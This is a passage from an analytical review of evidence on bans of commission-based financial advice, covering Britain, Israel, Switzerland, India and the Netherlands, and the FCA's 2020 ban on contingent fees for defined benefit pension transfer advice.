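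Critics feared that explicit fees would create an "advice gap" by leaving people with modest savings without an adviser. Before the ban, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that up to 5.5 million people might stop receiving advice, either because they would not pay or because firms would drop them. Europe Economics doubted that people who chose not to pay belonged in the gap, and it found few who were willing to pay but could not find an adviser. Advisers had dropped about 310,000 unprofitable clients in a year but gained 820,000, and Towers Watson estimated that the country needed 25,000 advisers and had about 30,000. In response, APFA (2014), the advisers' trade body, pointed to the fall in adviser numbers. Ring (2016), in *The retail distribution review*, accepted that the reform had reduced commission bias but argued that it was failing many consumers. The FCA later found that 8% of adults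 had taken advice in the previous year, up from 6% in 2017. However, the average client had more than £150,000 under advice, and 54% of people with at least £10,000 to invest had received no professional support. Causes other than the ban are possible, because the share of the population using advice had already fallen from 25% in 2008 to 13% in 2012.

### Payments that worked like commission

Some providers went on paying advice firms in other ways. In 2013 the FCA examined agreements under which life insurers paid these firms for services or help with distribution. Murphy reported in the trade magazine *Professional Adviser* that the sample covered 26 insurers and advice firms. The FCA's *GC13/5 Supervising retail investment advice* set out the results and warned that insurers were making payments to secure distribution of their products.

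According to the FCA, some of the arrangements gave firms a reason to promote one insurer's product to their own advisers. In one joint venture, the provider paid the advice firm substantial upfront fees, and the firm's profits grew as it sent more business to the venture. An adviser at such a firm might receive none of the money, but her employer could still steer her towards the insurer that paid it. The ban on commission should have ended this kind of provider bias.

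National sales figures cannot be used to detect bias in an adviser's choice of provider. If an adviser recommends one insurer's pension over another's similar pension, total pension sales stay the same. A good deal of this bias could therefore still have remained after bond sales fell.

In January 2014 the FCA issued final guidance that made advisers and providers jointly responsible for managing the resulting conflicts of interest. The regulator evidently did not think the original ban was enough. It also reviewed provider payments again and published the findings in April 2016, according to the RPC's *Thematic review* (2017), an official opinion on the exercise.

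Advisers could also have made up for lost commission by selling more of the products that still paid it, such as life cover and mortgages. Europe Economics found no clear evidence that they had. Commission on non-investment business stayed at around 15% of advisers' income between the third quarter of 2013 and the second quarter of 2014. These figures begin after the ban, so they would not show a jump in the first months of 2013. But retail investments' share of advice firms' revenue rose from 73% to 80% in the years after 2009, and a large move into life cover and mortgages would have reduced that share.

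### The missing evidence on suitability

Europe Economics thought advice had probably improved, because the product mix had changed and advisers were better qualified, but it left firm conclusions about quality to later work. For suitability, the FCA's 2020 evaluation relied on the regulator's own 2016 review of advice, which judged the advice suitable in 93.1% of cases. The evaluation gives no comparable figure from before the ban, so it cannot show whether advice had become more suitable. In the unsuitable cases, one common fault was that the firm had recommended a needless switch of products, which a contingent fee still rewards.

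One of several other signs of success the regulator had chosen in advance was that firms would sell fewer of the products that used to pay high commission and more of the cheap ones. On this measure, the 2020 evaluation reports only revenue. Commission fell from 56% of firms' revenue from retail investments in 2013 to 16% in 2019, but these figures don't show which products the firms recommended.

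Better advice was also expected to reduce needless switching, so that clients kept their products for longer. The share of customers who stopped paying into their policies changed little from year to year. These figures come from large insurers and cover only insurance products, some of which had become much less common since the ban. They are weak evidence that the reform failed, but they do not suggest that advice improved.

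In 2020, 56% of clients who had taken advice in the past year rated their satisfaction at nine or ten out of ten, up from 48% in 2017. But this improvement came more than four years after the ban, and clients are poor judges of advice. Many of those the FCA interviewed judged its value by how well their investments had performed. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between clients and firms, opened fewer new cases against advisers, but complaints made directly to advice firms rose.

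In a direct test, the same reviewers would have judged samples of client files from before and after the ban by the same standard, but neither evaluation did this.

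## Studies that compare affected and unaffected products, firms or countries

Sales of investment bonds fell in Britain after the ban, but around the same time banks were leaving the advice business and new exams came in. A comparison group can remove such influences if they affect both groups equally. If annual charges fall by 0.6 percentage points on funds that lose their commission and by 0.2 points on funds that never paid any, the estimated effect of the rule is the difference, 0.4 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. They also have to rule out other events that affected only one group at the same time, and effects of the rule on the comparison group. For example, if investors sell unaffected funds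 to buy affected ones, the method counts the same money twice.

### Fund charges after Israel's commission cut

An Israeli reform comes close to meeting these conditions. Banks sell about 97% of Israeli fund shares through their own advisers, and fund companies pay the banks a yearly commission at rates the government sets. In May 2013 the government cut some rates far more than others.

| Type of fund | Yearly commission before | Yearly commission after |
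|---|---|---|
| Actively managed share funds | 0.8% | 0.35% |
| Actively managed mixed funds | 0.4% | 0.35% |
| Actively managed bond funds | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| Money market funds | 0.125% | 0.1% |
| Index funds | 0% | 0% |

Sokolinski (2023), in *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice*, compared 261 actively managed share funds with 1,209 funds of the other types between 2011 and 2015. After he adjusted for differences in size, age and past returns, charges and inflows in the two groups followed similar paths until May 2013 and diverged immediately afterwards. The results were much the same when he used only share index funds for comparison, or matched each active share fund with a similar fund of another type.

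Annual charges on the share funds fell by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, roughly the size of the cut in commission. Fund companies therefore passed almost the whole saving on to investors, about 40 shekels a year on every 10,000 invested. Monthly net inflows also rose by 2.4% of a fund's assets relative to the comparison group, from an average of 4.3% before the reform.

Sokolinski thought investors were responding to the lower charges. To test this, he used data from before the reform to estimate how strongly each fund's inflows depended on its charges. The reform raised monthly inflows by 2.0 percentage points in funds with less price-sensitive investors and by 2.7 points, or 35% more, in funds with more price-sensitive investors.

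Sokolinski considers it unlikely that advisers instead sold the share funds harder to make up for the lower commission, because Israeli law forbids banks to pay advisers according to their sales. He also points out that share funds gained more new money than mixed funds after the reform, although both paid the same 0.35%. The explanation is also unlikely under Inderst and Ottaviani's model, in which advisers who followed commission would have recommended share funds less often once those funds stopped paying banks twice as much as mixed funds.

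The study is good evidence that lower commissions can lower prices, but it provides little evidence about whether advice improved, because it measures charges and flows of money, not whether the funds suited the people who bought them. The extra money went into funds that charged an average of 2.38% a year over the period, while index funds charged 0.18%. Some new investors might have done better in an index fund, or might have needed to keep their savings in the bank. Advisers also could not earn a bonus on sales even before 2013, so the reform may have had little product bias to remove.

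The study also doesn't show displacement. No other type of fund lost money because of the reform, so advisers do not seem to have moved clients from one type to another. Sokolinski reports that the banks' commission revenue from the share funds rose by about 7% relative to other funds, which would have given them less reason to look for new income elsewhere. But this is hard to reconcile with his other results. The commission rate fell by more than half, so assets would have had to more than double for revenue to rise, whereas the share funds' part of the market grew by about 40% over two years. If the banks did lose revenue, they had a motive to make it up elsewhere, and the study didn't check whether they did so outside the fund market.

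Israel also reduced commission without banning it. Sokolinski warns against applying the results to a full ban, which may make it harder for investors to find products. In 2025 a joint task force of Israel's central bank, finance ministry and securities regulator suggested going further by abolishing the distribution fee and charging clients directly for advice, according to *Reforming Payment Models for Securities and Advisory Services*, a briefing by the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande.

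### Recommended funds on British investment platforms

Researchers can observe recommendations more directly on British investment platforms, because some publish "best buy" lists of funds for people who invest without an adviser. These lists are influential. About 300,000 clients of Hargreaves Lansdown, the largest platform, followed its recommendation of a fund run by Woodford Investment Management, which later collapsed.

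Until the ban reached platforms in 2014, a platform could gain from recommending a fund in two ways. Fund managers paid it part of their annual charge, typically 0.5% to 0.75% of the money invested, and some paid more than others. Many platforms also belonged to groups that earned management fees when clients bought the group's own funds. The ban ended the commission, and each platform now charges clients the same fee whichever fund they choose, but the groups still earn management fees on their own funds.

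*Best buys and own brands* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2019) used confidential records from the FCA on three platforms that together held over half of this market. The records covered 2006 to 2015 and included what each fund paid each platform. The study estimated how likely a fund was to join or leave a list each month, given its past performance, cost, size and independent ratings.

Before the ban, funds that paid platforms more were more likely to be on the lists. Paying the platform an extra 0.42% of the money invested raised a fund's estimated long-run chance of being on a list from 4.2% to 6.4%. High-paying funds might have been better in ways the researchers could not measure, so Cookson and colleagues also checked ratings by analysts at Morningstar, a research firm that had nothing to gain from the payments. Those analysts did not favour the funds that paid platforms more,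 which suggests that the payments influenced which funds the platforms listed.

After the ban, platforms tended to replace funds that had paid them more with funds that had paid less. Their lists also began to contain information about future performance that Morningstar's ratings did not. This is some of the clearest evidence of realignment from any of the bans, because the researchers studied the recommendations themselves and knew what each fund had paid.

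The same lists also show signs of displacement towards platforms' own-brand funds. The preference for these funds was small and statistically insignificant before the ban but clear afterwards, both in which funds platforms added and in which they kept. Over the whole period, the estimates imply that 14.6% of own-brand funds would be on a list in the long run, compared with 3.9% of otherwise identical funds from other companies.

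Cookson and colleagues suggest that other companies' funds became less attractive to recommend once they stopped paying commission. The share of own-brand funds that appeared on the lists stayed roughly constant, while the share of other companies' funds that did so fell. Platforms therefore cut back on recommending rivals' funds rather than filling their lists with their own, which is a milder form of displacement than the headline suggests. Because the ban covered all British platforms, there is no unaffected platform to compare them with, and the lists might have become shorter anyway.

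Platforms' bias toward their own funds may also have done less harm than the old bias toward funds that paid them high commission. Investors could usually see when a platform was recommending its own fund, and they responded less to those recommendations. They could not see the commission, and they followed recommendations of high-commission funds as readily as any others. It is unclear how much the old bias cost investors, because in an earlier version of the study, published by the FCA, Cookson and colleagues found that listed funds paying higher commission did not perform worse than other listed funds.

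The total annual cost to investors on the platforms also fell, by 0.26 percentage points for funds available both before and after the change, and by 0.33 points when funds that platforms dropped or added are included. That saves £26 to £33 a year on £10,000, though some of the saving may reflect a general fall in fund charges. Clients who used an adviser did not clearly save money, because advisers' own fees did not fall after the ban.

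### Swiss banks and their own funds

In Switzerland, displacement seems to have gone further. In October 2012 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that when a client delegates portfolio management to a bank, commissions from product providers belong to the client. Banks had earned 4.2 billion francs from such payments that year, according to Swissinfo. The ruling also covered commissions that a bank's fund business paid to the part of the bank that looked after clients, but a banking group could still keep the management fee on its own funds.

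*Financial advisors' conflicts of interest may merely be shifted* (Schaub and Straumann, 2023) covers over 20,000 portfolios belonging to more than 10,000 bank clients between 2010 and 2020. After the ruling, the banks' own funds and structured products (investments whose return follows a formula tied to other assets) made up a significantly larger share of the portfolios. The banks' own funds had lower risk-adjusted returns than other funds on the market. Schaub and Straumann conclude that the ruling moved the conflict of interest elsewhere and left clients with worse returns.

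The shift into own-bank products is what one would expect from displacement, since the banks lost one source of income from choosing products and moved clients' money towards another. The size of the harm is less certain. Klement, in *Kickbacks are bad for clients*, reports from an earlier draft of the study that the share of in-house funds rose by 5 to 10 percentage points and that portfolio performance fell by 0.9% to 1.6% a year. For a shift of a tenth of a portfolio to reduce its whole return by 0.9%, the money moved would have to earn 9% a year less than before. Few funds are that much worse than their rivals. The larger holdings of structured products may explain some of the fall, but much of it probably had another cause.

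In both the British and the Swiss case, the firm decided which products to favour. A bank's investment committee can quickly replace its list of approved funds, and its staff then have to follow the new list whatever they believe. These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether individual advisers keep their old habits when their own pay changes.

### Two Indian studies

Until 2009, Indian funds could take an entry load, a one-off charge on new investments that paid the person who sold the fund. The regulator then banned it. Sokolinski reports that *On the Impact of Regulating Commissions* (Anagol, Marisetty and colleagues, 2017) found no evidence that the ban affected how much money flowed into funds.

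This is surprising if sellers had been pushing funds to earn the load. The load may have mattered less to sellers than critics thought, or two effects may have cancelled out, because the ban made funds cheaper for investors but less profitable for sellers. Total flows cannot show which explanation is right, whether sellers recommended more suitable funds, or whether they spent more of their time on other products that still paid well. The study therefore doesn't support either realignment or displacement.

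For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent people posing as customers to life insurance agents and recorded what the agents recommended. Agents tended to recommend products that paid high commission, even when these did not suit the customer. During the study, a new rule required agents to disclose their commission on one type of policy. Agents then turned to other policies with high commissions that they did not have to disclose.

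This is displacement in the strict sense. The method is well suited to detecting it because the researchers chose in advance the needs that visitors described, so a change in what real customers wanted cannot explain the result. But the rule only made one commission visible and left the others hidden. It did not change what agents earned, so they still had a reason to favour high-commission products. The study suggests that a rule covering only part of a market, as Britain's did, may push advisers towards the products it leaves out, though Europe Economics found no clear sign that British advisers had moved into life cover.

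### Who seeks advice in the Netherlands, and what they are told

A ban can change how many people seek advice as well as what advisers tell them. The Dutch evidence is much stronger on how many seek advice.

Kramer's survey experiment on mortgage advice randomly assigned people to the old or the new way of paying. This makes the two groups alike apart from chance differences, so the comparison does not depend on the assumption of parallel trends. The separate fee discouraged people from choosing an adviser more when they were refinancing than when they were taking out a new mortgage. Among those refinancing, the share choosing an adviser fell from 66% to 45%. The fee also made people sensitive to price. For a new mortgage, it reduced demand for advice by 3 percentage points when advice cost €1,050 more than going without, and by 14 points when advice cost €1,800 more.

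The share choosing advice fell most among people who did best on a test of financial knowledge, from 69% to 47%. Among those who did worst, it fell from 81% to 70%. So the fee mostly put off people who were better able to manage alone, but it also put off some who probably were not. The experiment cannot show how many real borrowers went without advice or what happened to them.

Real investors were also moving away from advice. About two years into the ban, Kockelkoren, a board member of the Dutch regulator, the AFM, said in the speech *Protecting financial consumers and retail products* that the share of investment customers who bought without advice had risen from 70% to 75%, and the share who handed their portfolio to a manager had risen from 6% to 11%. If all other customers received advice, the advised share fell from 24% to 14%. But Kockelkoren noted that the shift had started after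 the 2008 financial crisis, so the ban cannot explain all of it.

Customers who did without advice gained from the ban because they stopped paying for advice. Many had paid 0.75% a year, as much as people who received full advice, and now paid no more than 0.25%. Kockelkoren put the total saving at €300 million a year.

In the summer of 2014 the AFM checked whether firms had stopped taking commission. It examined agreements and payments at a random sample of 53 medium-sized and large advisers and intermediaries, 9 product providers and 4 service firms, and found that they generally complied with the ban, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. Any bad advice that continued was therefore less likely to be caused by hidden commission than in Britain, where the FCA had found payments with much the same effect as commission. The AFM stressed that it had checked only compliance, not the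 effects of the ban.

The AFM examined well over a hundred client files and found that advice to ordinary investors often fell short, according to a speech by Kockelkoren. Advisers described the client's goal in very general terms, ignored savings held at other institutions, and asked how much risk the client wanted without working out how much the client could afford. Neutral pay does not correct these failures to learn about the client. They may have persisted from before the ban, but the speech includes no comparison with earlier files, so the advice may have been improving or getting worse.

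A more hopeful sign is that passive funds, which include tracker funds, doubled their share of Dutch retail investments from 8% to 16% between 2011 and 2014. However, index investing also grew in countries without a ban, including the United States, as Oxera's *Improving consumer engagement with financial services* points out. Most Dutch investors bought without advice, so much of the growth may have had nothing to do with advisers.

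The Dutch finance ministry's evaluation, sent to parliament in January 2018, could not separate the effects of the ban from those of the rules introduced before and alongside it. These included limits on upfront commission, a prohibition on bonuses for sales volume and a duty to disclose commission. The evaluation drew on market trends, laboratory experiments, interviews and a survey, but good data were not always available. Oxera, whose article draws on work for the German insurers' association, says the Dutch rules together removed problematic complex products and ended the steering of customers towards them. That would be realignment, but the ban may have caused only part of it. Fewer people sought advice, though use of pension products did not fall. Most Dutch workers belong to a pension scheme through their job, so losing an adviser may matter less there than in countries where people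 arrange their own pensions.

Campaigners have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. Eckhardt and Kotovskaia argue in *Ban on Commission in Financial Services Markets* (2023), a study funded by the German advice company MLP, that the Dutch and British bans made advice harder to get, especially for people with less money. BETTER FINANCE, a European investors' group, says in its *Evidence Paper on Detrimental Effects of Inducements* (2022) that the evaluations in both countries found no advice gap. As in Britain, part of the disagreement is over whether the gap includes people who choose not to pay for advice.

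Better data may settle some of this. Spickers and Jochem, at the University of Amsterdam, have begun a study of the Dutch ban that covers who seeks advice, how good the advice is, which products advisers offer and what households end up owning.

### Comparisons of whole countries

Two studies that compare household returns in countries with and without bans disagree. Sebastian, Noth and Grafe (2023), at the University of Regensburg, studied mostly rich OECD countries from 1997 to 2020 and found that household wealth earned between 1.5% and 2% a year more in countries with a ban. Over 40 years, that would leave a household with almost twice as much money. *Effects of inducement bans* (2023), by the German fund industry's association, BVI, found no significant gain in household returns after the British and Dutch bans. BVI has an interest in the answer because its members sell funds through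 commission-paid advisers, but its result is the more plausible of the two.

The Regensburg estimate is too large for commission to explain. A British investor who paid 3% at the start and 0.5% a year lost about 0.8% a year to commission over ten years, and only on the money invested through an adviser. Removing that commission without adding a fee could not have raised the return on all of a household's wealth by 1.5%. Biased advice can cost clients more than the commission, but it too affects only part of their wealth. Most of the gap must come from other differences between the countries, such as their pension systems and how much of their savings people hold in shares.

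Comparing countries is a poor way to answer this question because there are few of them and they differ in many ways. A stock market boom in one country can change investors' returns more than its rules on advisers plausibly could. National returns also mix the savings of people who took advice with those of people who never did, so even a reliable estimate of a ban's effect on returns could not show whether any adviser had changed a recommendation.

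## Pension transfer mis-selling and the 2020 ban on contingent fees

After the 2013 ban, British advisers could still use contingent charging, in which the client pays only if a transaction goes ahead. The practice became a scandal in advice on defined benefit (DB) pension transfers, and the FCA banned it for most of that market in October 2020. The 2020 ban is a second case of a regulator removing an incentive after finding bad advice, and this time the FCA had records of how most firms charged before and after.

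### Why transfers boomed after 2015

A defined benefit (DB) pension pays an income for life that usually rises with prices. The scheme bears the risk that its investments do badly or that the member lives to 100. Someone with a defined contribution (DC) pension owns a pot of investments and bears both risks. In 2015 the government's "pension freedoms" gave people with DC pensions much more choice about how and when to take their money. Members of DB schemes could use these freedoms only if they first transferred to a DC scheme, and over 6 million were eligible to transfer.

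Low interest rates made the exchange look generous. The sum a scheme offers, called the transfer value, is an estimate of what the future pension is worth today, and it rises when the yield on gilts (British government bonds) falls. For example, an income of £10,000 a year for 25 years is worth about £156,000 today at a discount rate of 4%, and about £220,000 at 1%. According to the FCA's *Improving the quality of pension transfer advice* (2018), transfer values had been at record levels since 2016 and averaged over £250,000. The regulator estimated that 100,000 people a year were leaving DB schemes and taking £20 billion to £30 billion with them.

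The law also required anyone giving up benefits worth more than £30,000 to take advice first. The government intended this as a protection, because most people are better off keeping a DB pension. But many clients saw the advice as an obstacle to getting their money, and the FCA's consultation paper *Pension transfer advice* (2019) describes it as a "grudge purchase" for many of them. These clients knew little about either kind of pension, had three months before the scheme's offer lapsed, and often did not realise that doing nothing was usually the right decision.

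### A fee the 2013 ban did not cover

The 2013 ban covered commission set by product providers, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2011). A contingent fee was legal because the advice firm agreed it with the client. The provider could deduct the fee from the transferred pension, so clients with no savings could pay thousands of pounds for advice, but only if they transferred. The Personal Finance Society's *Good Practice Guide* (2015) accepted that firms would keep charging this way and told them to set up controls against bias.

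Contingent fees were also large, at 2% to 3% of the transfer value according to the FCA's 2019 paper. On a pension worth £350,000, that was £7,000 to £10,500. Clients who stayed in their scheme paid much less, and often nothing, so those who transferred covered the cost of advising those who didn't. Firms whose fee didn't depend on their advice typically charged £2,500 to £3,500.

In the 18 months to March 2020, 60% of firms in the market used contingent charging, according to the FCA's *Defined benefit pension transfers market data October 2018-March 2020*. Advisers charging this way recommended a transfer to 39,414 clients, about 80% of all clients advised to transfer.

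The simpler explanation for the boom in transfers is that the 2013 ban left a sales incentive in place, and the pension freedoms then made it far more valuable. Transfers took off after the law changed in 2015 and transfer values rose, two years after commission ended. This timing fits poorly with the other explanation, that advisers who could no longer earn commission on bonds turned to pensions instead. No study has tracked whether the advisers who used to sell bonds were the ones who moved into transfers.

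### British Steel

The best-known case began in 2017, when Tata Steel restructured the British Steel Pension Scheme. Members had from 1 October to 22 December to decide what to do with their pensions, and those who wanted to transfer out had until February 2018 to complete the paperwork. About 7,700 members transferred out after taking advice. The FCA estimates that 54% of the advice was suitable, which implies that roughly 3,500 people gave up a guaranteed pension on unsuitable advice.

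In March 2026 the Complaints Commissioner (2026), who reviews complaints against the FCA, reported on a complaint by 189 former members. The Commissioner held the advisers primarily responsible but found that the FCA had contributed. Its own file reviews had shown widespread bad transfer advice before the restructuring, and it had not acted on several known weaknesses:

- Advisers could charge contingent fees, although the FCA recognised the conflict of interest.
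- The FCA had not yet raised the qualifications it required of transfer advisers.
- Its rules on professional indemnity insurance, which pays clients when a firm has given negligent advice, were unclear, and some firms had too little cover.
- Small firms could advise on hundreds of transfers, although a single bad one could cost more than the firm's entire capital.
- During the months when members were deciding, the FCA did not know which firms were advising them.

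The FCA (2026) rejected the finding that it had been "behind the curve". It said its rules had treated transfers as unsuitable by default since 2007, and that firms were responsible for following them. It also argued that it could not have banned contingent fees immediately, because the law requires a consultation and a cost-benefit analysis. It added that a sudden ban might have left steelworkers unable to find an adviser.

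This explains why the FCA could not have stopped the fees in November 2017, when it says it first had intelligence it could act on, but not why it waited until March 2018 to ask for views on contingent charging. By then the steelworkers' deadline had passed, and the FCA's first round of file reviews had been over for two years.

The FCA says it has secured about £106 million in redress for 1,870 former members. The average was about £57,000, several times the fee an adviser would usually have earned on a transfer. The Commissioner doubted that money could fully make up for what they had lost, because many were too young to buy a guaranteed income with it and had to carry the investment risk until they retired.

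The British Steel case is weaker evidence about the effect of contingent fees. These fees were common throughout the market, yet the FCA assumed in 2020 that almost 70% of all DB transfer advice was suitable, compared with 54% of the advice given to the steelworkers. Unless the steelworkers' advisers used contingent fees much more than others, something else must have made their advice worse. The short deadline and the number of people who needed advice at once are likely reasons.

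### Did contingent fees cause the bad advice?

The most striking evidence against contingent fees comes from a freedom of information request by LCP, a pension consultancy. *Over 65% of contingent charging DB clients transferred pension* (Angeloni, 2021) reports that 68.25% of clients transferred their pensions at the 641 firms that charged only contingent fees, compared with 27.97% at the 373 firms that never charged them. The FCA had no comparable data for another 335 firms that used both contingent and non-contingent fees.

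LCP acknowledged that other factors might be involved, according to Pensions Age's *FOI request highlights impact of contingent charging on DB pension transfers*. Clients and firms chose each other. Someone with no savings might have had to use a contingent-fee firm because he could pay only out of the pension. Some fixed-fee firms advised whole workforces whose employer had offered them money to leave its scheme, and many of those workers may never have wanted to transfer. But people who expected to stay in their scheme had a good reason to prefer a contingent fee, since they would pay nothing if they did, and this would have made the gap smaller.

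Screening is a more serious problem. A contingent-fee firm earns nothing from advising a client to stay, so it has a reason to turn away poor candidates before the paid work begins. Suppose 100 people ask about transferring and 30 of them should. A fixed-fee firm advises all 100 and recommends a transfer to 30. A contingent-fee firm tells 55 people in a free first conversation that a transfer looks unwise, advises the other 45, and recommends a transfer to the same 30. The fixed-fee firm recommends a transfer to 30% of the people it advises and the contingent-fee firm to 67%, although the same people transfer.

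The FCA's market data give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Over the 18 months to March 2020, firms reported that 20,633 people dropped out after such a conversation, known as triage. Contingent-fee advisers recommended a transfer to 39,414 clients. If that was 68% of the people they saw, they saw about 58,000. Adding all 20,633 dropouts to that total would lower the share advised to transfer to about 50%, still far above 28%. This estimate is crude because the two sets of figures may not cover the same firms and some screening goes unrecorded, but triage on the reported scale could explain less than half of the gap.

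The FCA was slow to accept that contingent fees were to blame. When it announced new rules on transfer advice in October 2018, it said its evidence did not show that these fees were the main cause of poor outcomes. A small majority of respondents to its consultation opposed a ban. Some pointed to poor advice from firms that charged fixed fees. Others argued that annual fees for managing the transferred money gave advisers a stronger reason to recommend a transfer than the initial fee did.

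By July 2019 the FCA had changed its mind and supported a ban. It still thought nobody could prove that contingent fees caused unsuitable advice, because its reviewers had found unsuitable advice under every charging model. The labels for these models were also unreliable, since some firms claimed to charge everyone but never collected the fee from clients they advised to stay, which made the fee contingent in practice. The FCA based its case on the obvious conflict of interest and on new data showing that advisers had recommended a transfer to 69% of clients since 2015, and that 60% of firms had recommended one to at least three quarters of their clients.

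The FCA also estimated that bad transfer advice cost clients between £1.6 billion and £2 billion a year. That figure assumes that advice across the market was as poor as at the firms it had reviewed, where only about half of the advice was suitable. The FCA had picked those firms because they looked risky, so the true cost was probably lower.

LEBC, a national advice firm that had campaigned for the ban, stopped advising on transfers in September 2019 after an FCA review, which was awkward for the ban's other supporters. In *LEBC transfer halt 'shows quality of advice is bigger issue'*, Godfrey quoted a competitor who took this as proof that the quality of advice mattered more than the fee. One firm's withdrawal is weak evidence for that, particularly as the article does not give the FCA's reasons.

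Advisers recommended transfers less often while the contingent fee was still legal, which is a better argument against the fee being the sole cause. The share of clients they advised to transfer fell from 69% between April 2015 and September 2018 to 57% over the next 18 months. Including people who dropped out at triage, the share fell from 55% to 46%, so screening does not explain the decline. The pension consultancy Hymans Robertson (2020) noted that the FCA had also found suitability improving over time in its file reviews.

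Advisers had other reasons to become more cautious. The FCA was reviewing files and pressing firms to stop, and from April 2019 the Financial Ombudsman Service could award a wronged client as much as £350,000, up from £150,000. Insurers responded by raising premiums and excluding transfers from some policies. The median firm's premium rose from £20,437 in March 2019 to £35,000 in September 2020, according to *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, the FCA's evaluation of the ban (Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson, 2025). In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a higher cost of bad advice reduces bias, just as a smaller commission does.

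Some of the improvement may also have come from firms leaving the market. About 70% of the firms that the FCA identified as high risk in its 2018 review had stopped giving transfer advice by the end of that year.

The gap between the two kinds of firm is too large to dismiss, so contingent fees probably led to more transfers. The evidence does not show how many of those transfers were unsuitable, or how many would have gone ahead under a fixed fee.

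### What the 2020 ban required

The FCA published its final rules on 5 June 2020, and most took effect on 1 October. A firm must now charge the same for transfer advice whether or not it recommends a transfer and whether or not the client goes ahead. Firms that had already started work for a client on the old terms had until 1 January 2021 to finish.

The ban has an exception for people who cannot afford the advice and are either seriously ill, with a life expectancy below 75, or in serious financial difficulty. The FCA expected firms to try to evade the ban, so it proposed that they should not offset the fee against other work, charge only a token amount for the initial advice, or split the job between two advisers so that one was paid only if the client transferred.

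As in 2013, the ban was part of a package. Advisers had to complete 15 hours of training on transfers each year, consider any workplace pension available to the client as a place for the money, and show why any alternative was more suitable. They could also offer *abridged advice*, a shorter and cheaper service that ends either in a recommendation not to transfer or in a statement that the answer is unclear without full advice. Advisers still had a financial reason to recommend a transfer, because they could charge a yearly fee for managing the money afterwards.

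Most firms complied quickly. Of the remaining firms that had used contingent fees, just under 70% charged none in the first six months and over 90% charged none in the next six. About 5% of clients qualified for the exception at first and close to 1% later. The FCA had expected 11%, so firms do not seem to have used the exception to get around the ban.

Another possible loophole was the "insistent client", who transfers against the adviser's recommendation. Among clients whom advisers told to stay, the share who insisted on transferring rose from about 8% in the 18 months to March 2020 to just over 12% after the ban. Bridger and colleagues saw no evidence of gaming, because the number of such transfers fell and the share stayed below the 13% that the FCA had assumed. Even so, a firm that arranges an insistent client's transfer can earn the yearly fee afterwards and still have a record of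 advising against the transfer.

### Which firms stopped giving transfer advice

The evaluation's main statistical test examined whether the ban led firms to leave the market. Bridger and colleagues compared 882 firms that had charged at least one client a contingent fee in the two years before the ban with 397 that had charged none. The second group already complied, so its exits should show what would have happened without the ban. The data cover eight six-month periods, four on each side of October 2020. The main analysis left out another 105 firms that had not reported how they charged.

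The simplest estimate compares the last period before the FCA announced its final rules with the first period after they took effect. The technical annex to the FCA's *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020* (2025) gives the number of firms in each group that were advising on transfers. The percentages below are calculated from those numbers.

| | Contingent-fee firms | Other firms |
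|---|---|---|
| October 2019 to March 2020 | 680 | 280 |
| October 2020 to March 2021 | 430 | 159 |
| Fall in number of firms | 250 | 121 |
| Fall as a percentage | 37% | 43% |

The contingent-fee group lost 129 more firms than the other group, and the evaluation attributes those 129 exits to the ban. A regression covering all eight periods gives an estimate of 195, which is statistically significant at the 1% level.

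But the contingent-fee group started out more than twice as large, and it lost a smaller share of its firms. If it had shrunk at the same rate as the other group, 386 of its firms would have remained instead of 430. By this measure, the ban appears to have kept 44 firms in the market. The regression has the same problem, since the average number of contingent-fee firms fell by 46% after the announcement, from 723 to 389, while the average for other firms fell by 49%, from 285 to 146.

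The better comparison depends on what would have happened without the ban. The estimate of 129 assumes that the two groups would have lost the same number of firms, which is hard to believe when they differ so much in size. If higher insurance premiums drive one in five firms in each group out of the market, the larger group will lose more than twice as many as the smaller one.

Bridger and colleagues also estimated the ban's effect on the probability that an individual firm would keep giving transfer advice, which reduces the problem of unequal size. In a linear model, the estimated fall was 2.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5 points, which is not statistically significant. The effect was also not significant in a version that allowed for differences in firms' size, insurance costs and reliance on income from transfers. In a logistic model, which works with odds instead of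 probabilities, there was a significant fall of about 6 points. However, according to the annex, this result cannot be read as the effect of the ban with the same confidence.

The researchers also found a significant effect when they pretended that the ban had begun one period early. They concluded that firms had left when the FCA announced the rules, which its supervisors had also observed, so they counted the announcement period as part of the ban. This is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if contingent-fee firms had already been leaving in greater numbers for some other reason. When the researchers pretended that the ban had begun two periods early, the estimated loss of 91 firms was not significant, but that test used only eight data points and could easily have missed a real difference.

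Many firms stopped advising on transfers, but the study does not establish that the ban caused this. Both groups faced rising insurance costs, closer supervision and the pandemic, which could explain most of the decline. Bridger and colleagues call their findings inconclusive and acknowledge that other factors may have had a larger effect than the ban.

The departures may still have improved the average quality of advice. Bridger and colleagues sorted firms into high, medium and low risk using four warning signs that the FCA uses in supervision but does not disclose. The number of high-risk firms was rising before the announcement and fell afterwards, while the numbers of medium-risk and low-risk firms declined steadily throughout. This hints that the worst firms left, although most of those that the FCA had singled out in 2018 had gone long before the ban. Many of the departing firms also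 continued to give other kinds of advice, so their advisers may have carried any bad habits into work that the evaluation did not examine.

### Recommendations and fees after the ban

The ban took effect halfway through 2020/21. The share of fully advised clients whom advisers told to transfer then rose at first and stayed high for some time. The evaluation's yearly totals, from which the last column is calculated, show a similar pattern in completed transfers. If contingent fees had been pushing advisers towards transfers, one might expect them to recommend fewer once their fee no longer depended on the advice they gave.

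| Year to 31 March | Clients advised | Transfers | Transfers per client advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 58,956 | 32,452 | 55% |
| 2020/21 | 40,701 | 25,126 | 62% |
| 2021/22 | 36,216 | 22,434 | 62% |
| 2022/23 | 23,549 | 13,765 | 58% |
| 2023/24 | 9,239 | 3,981 | 43% |

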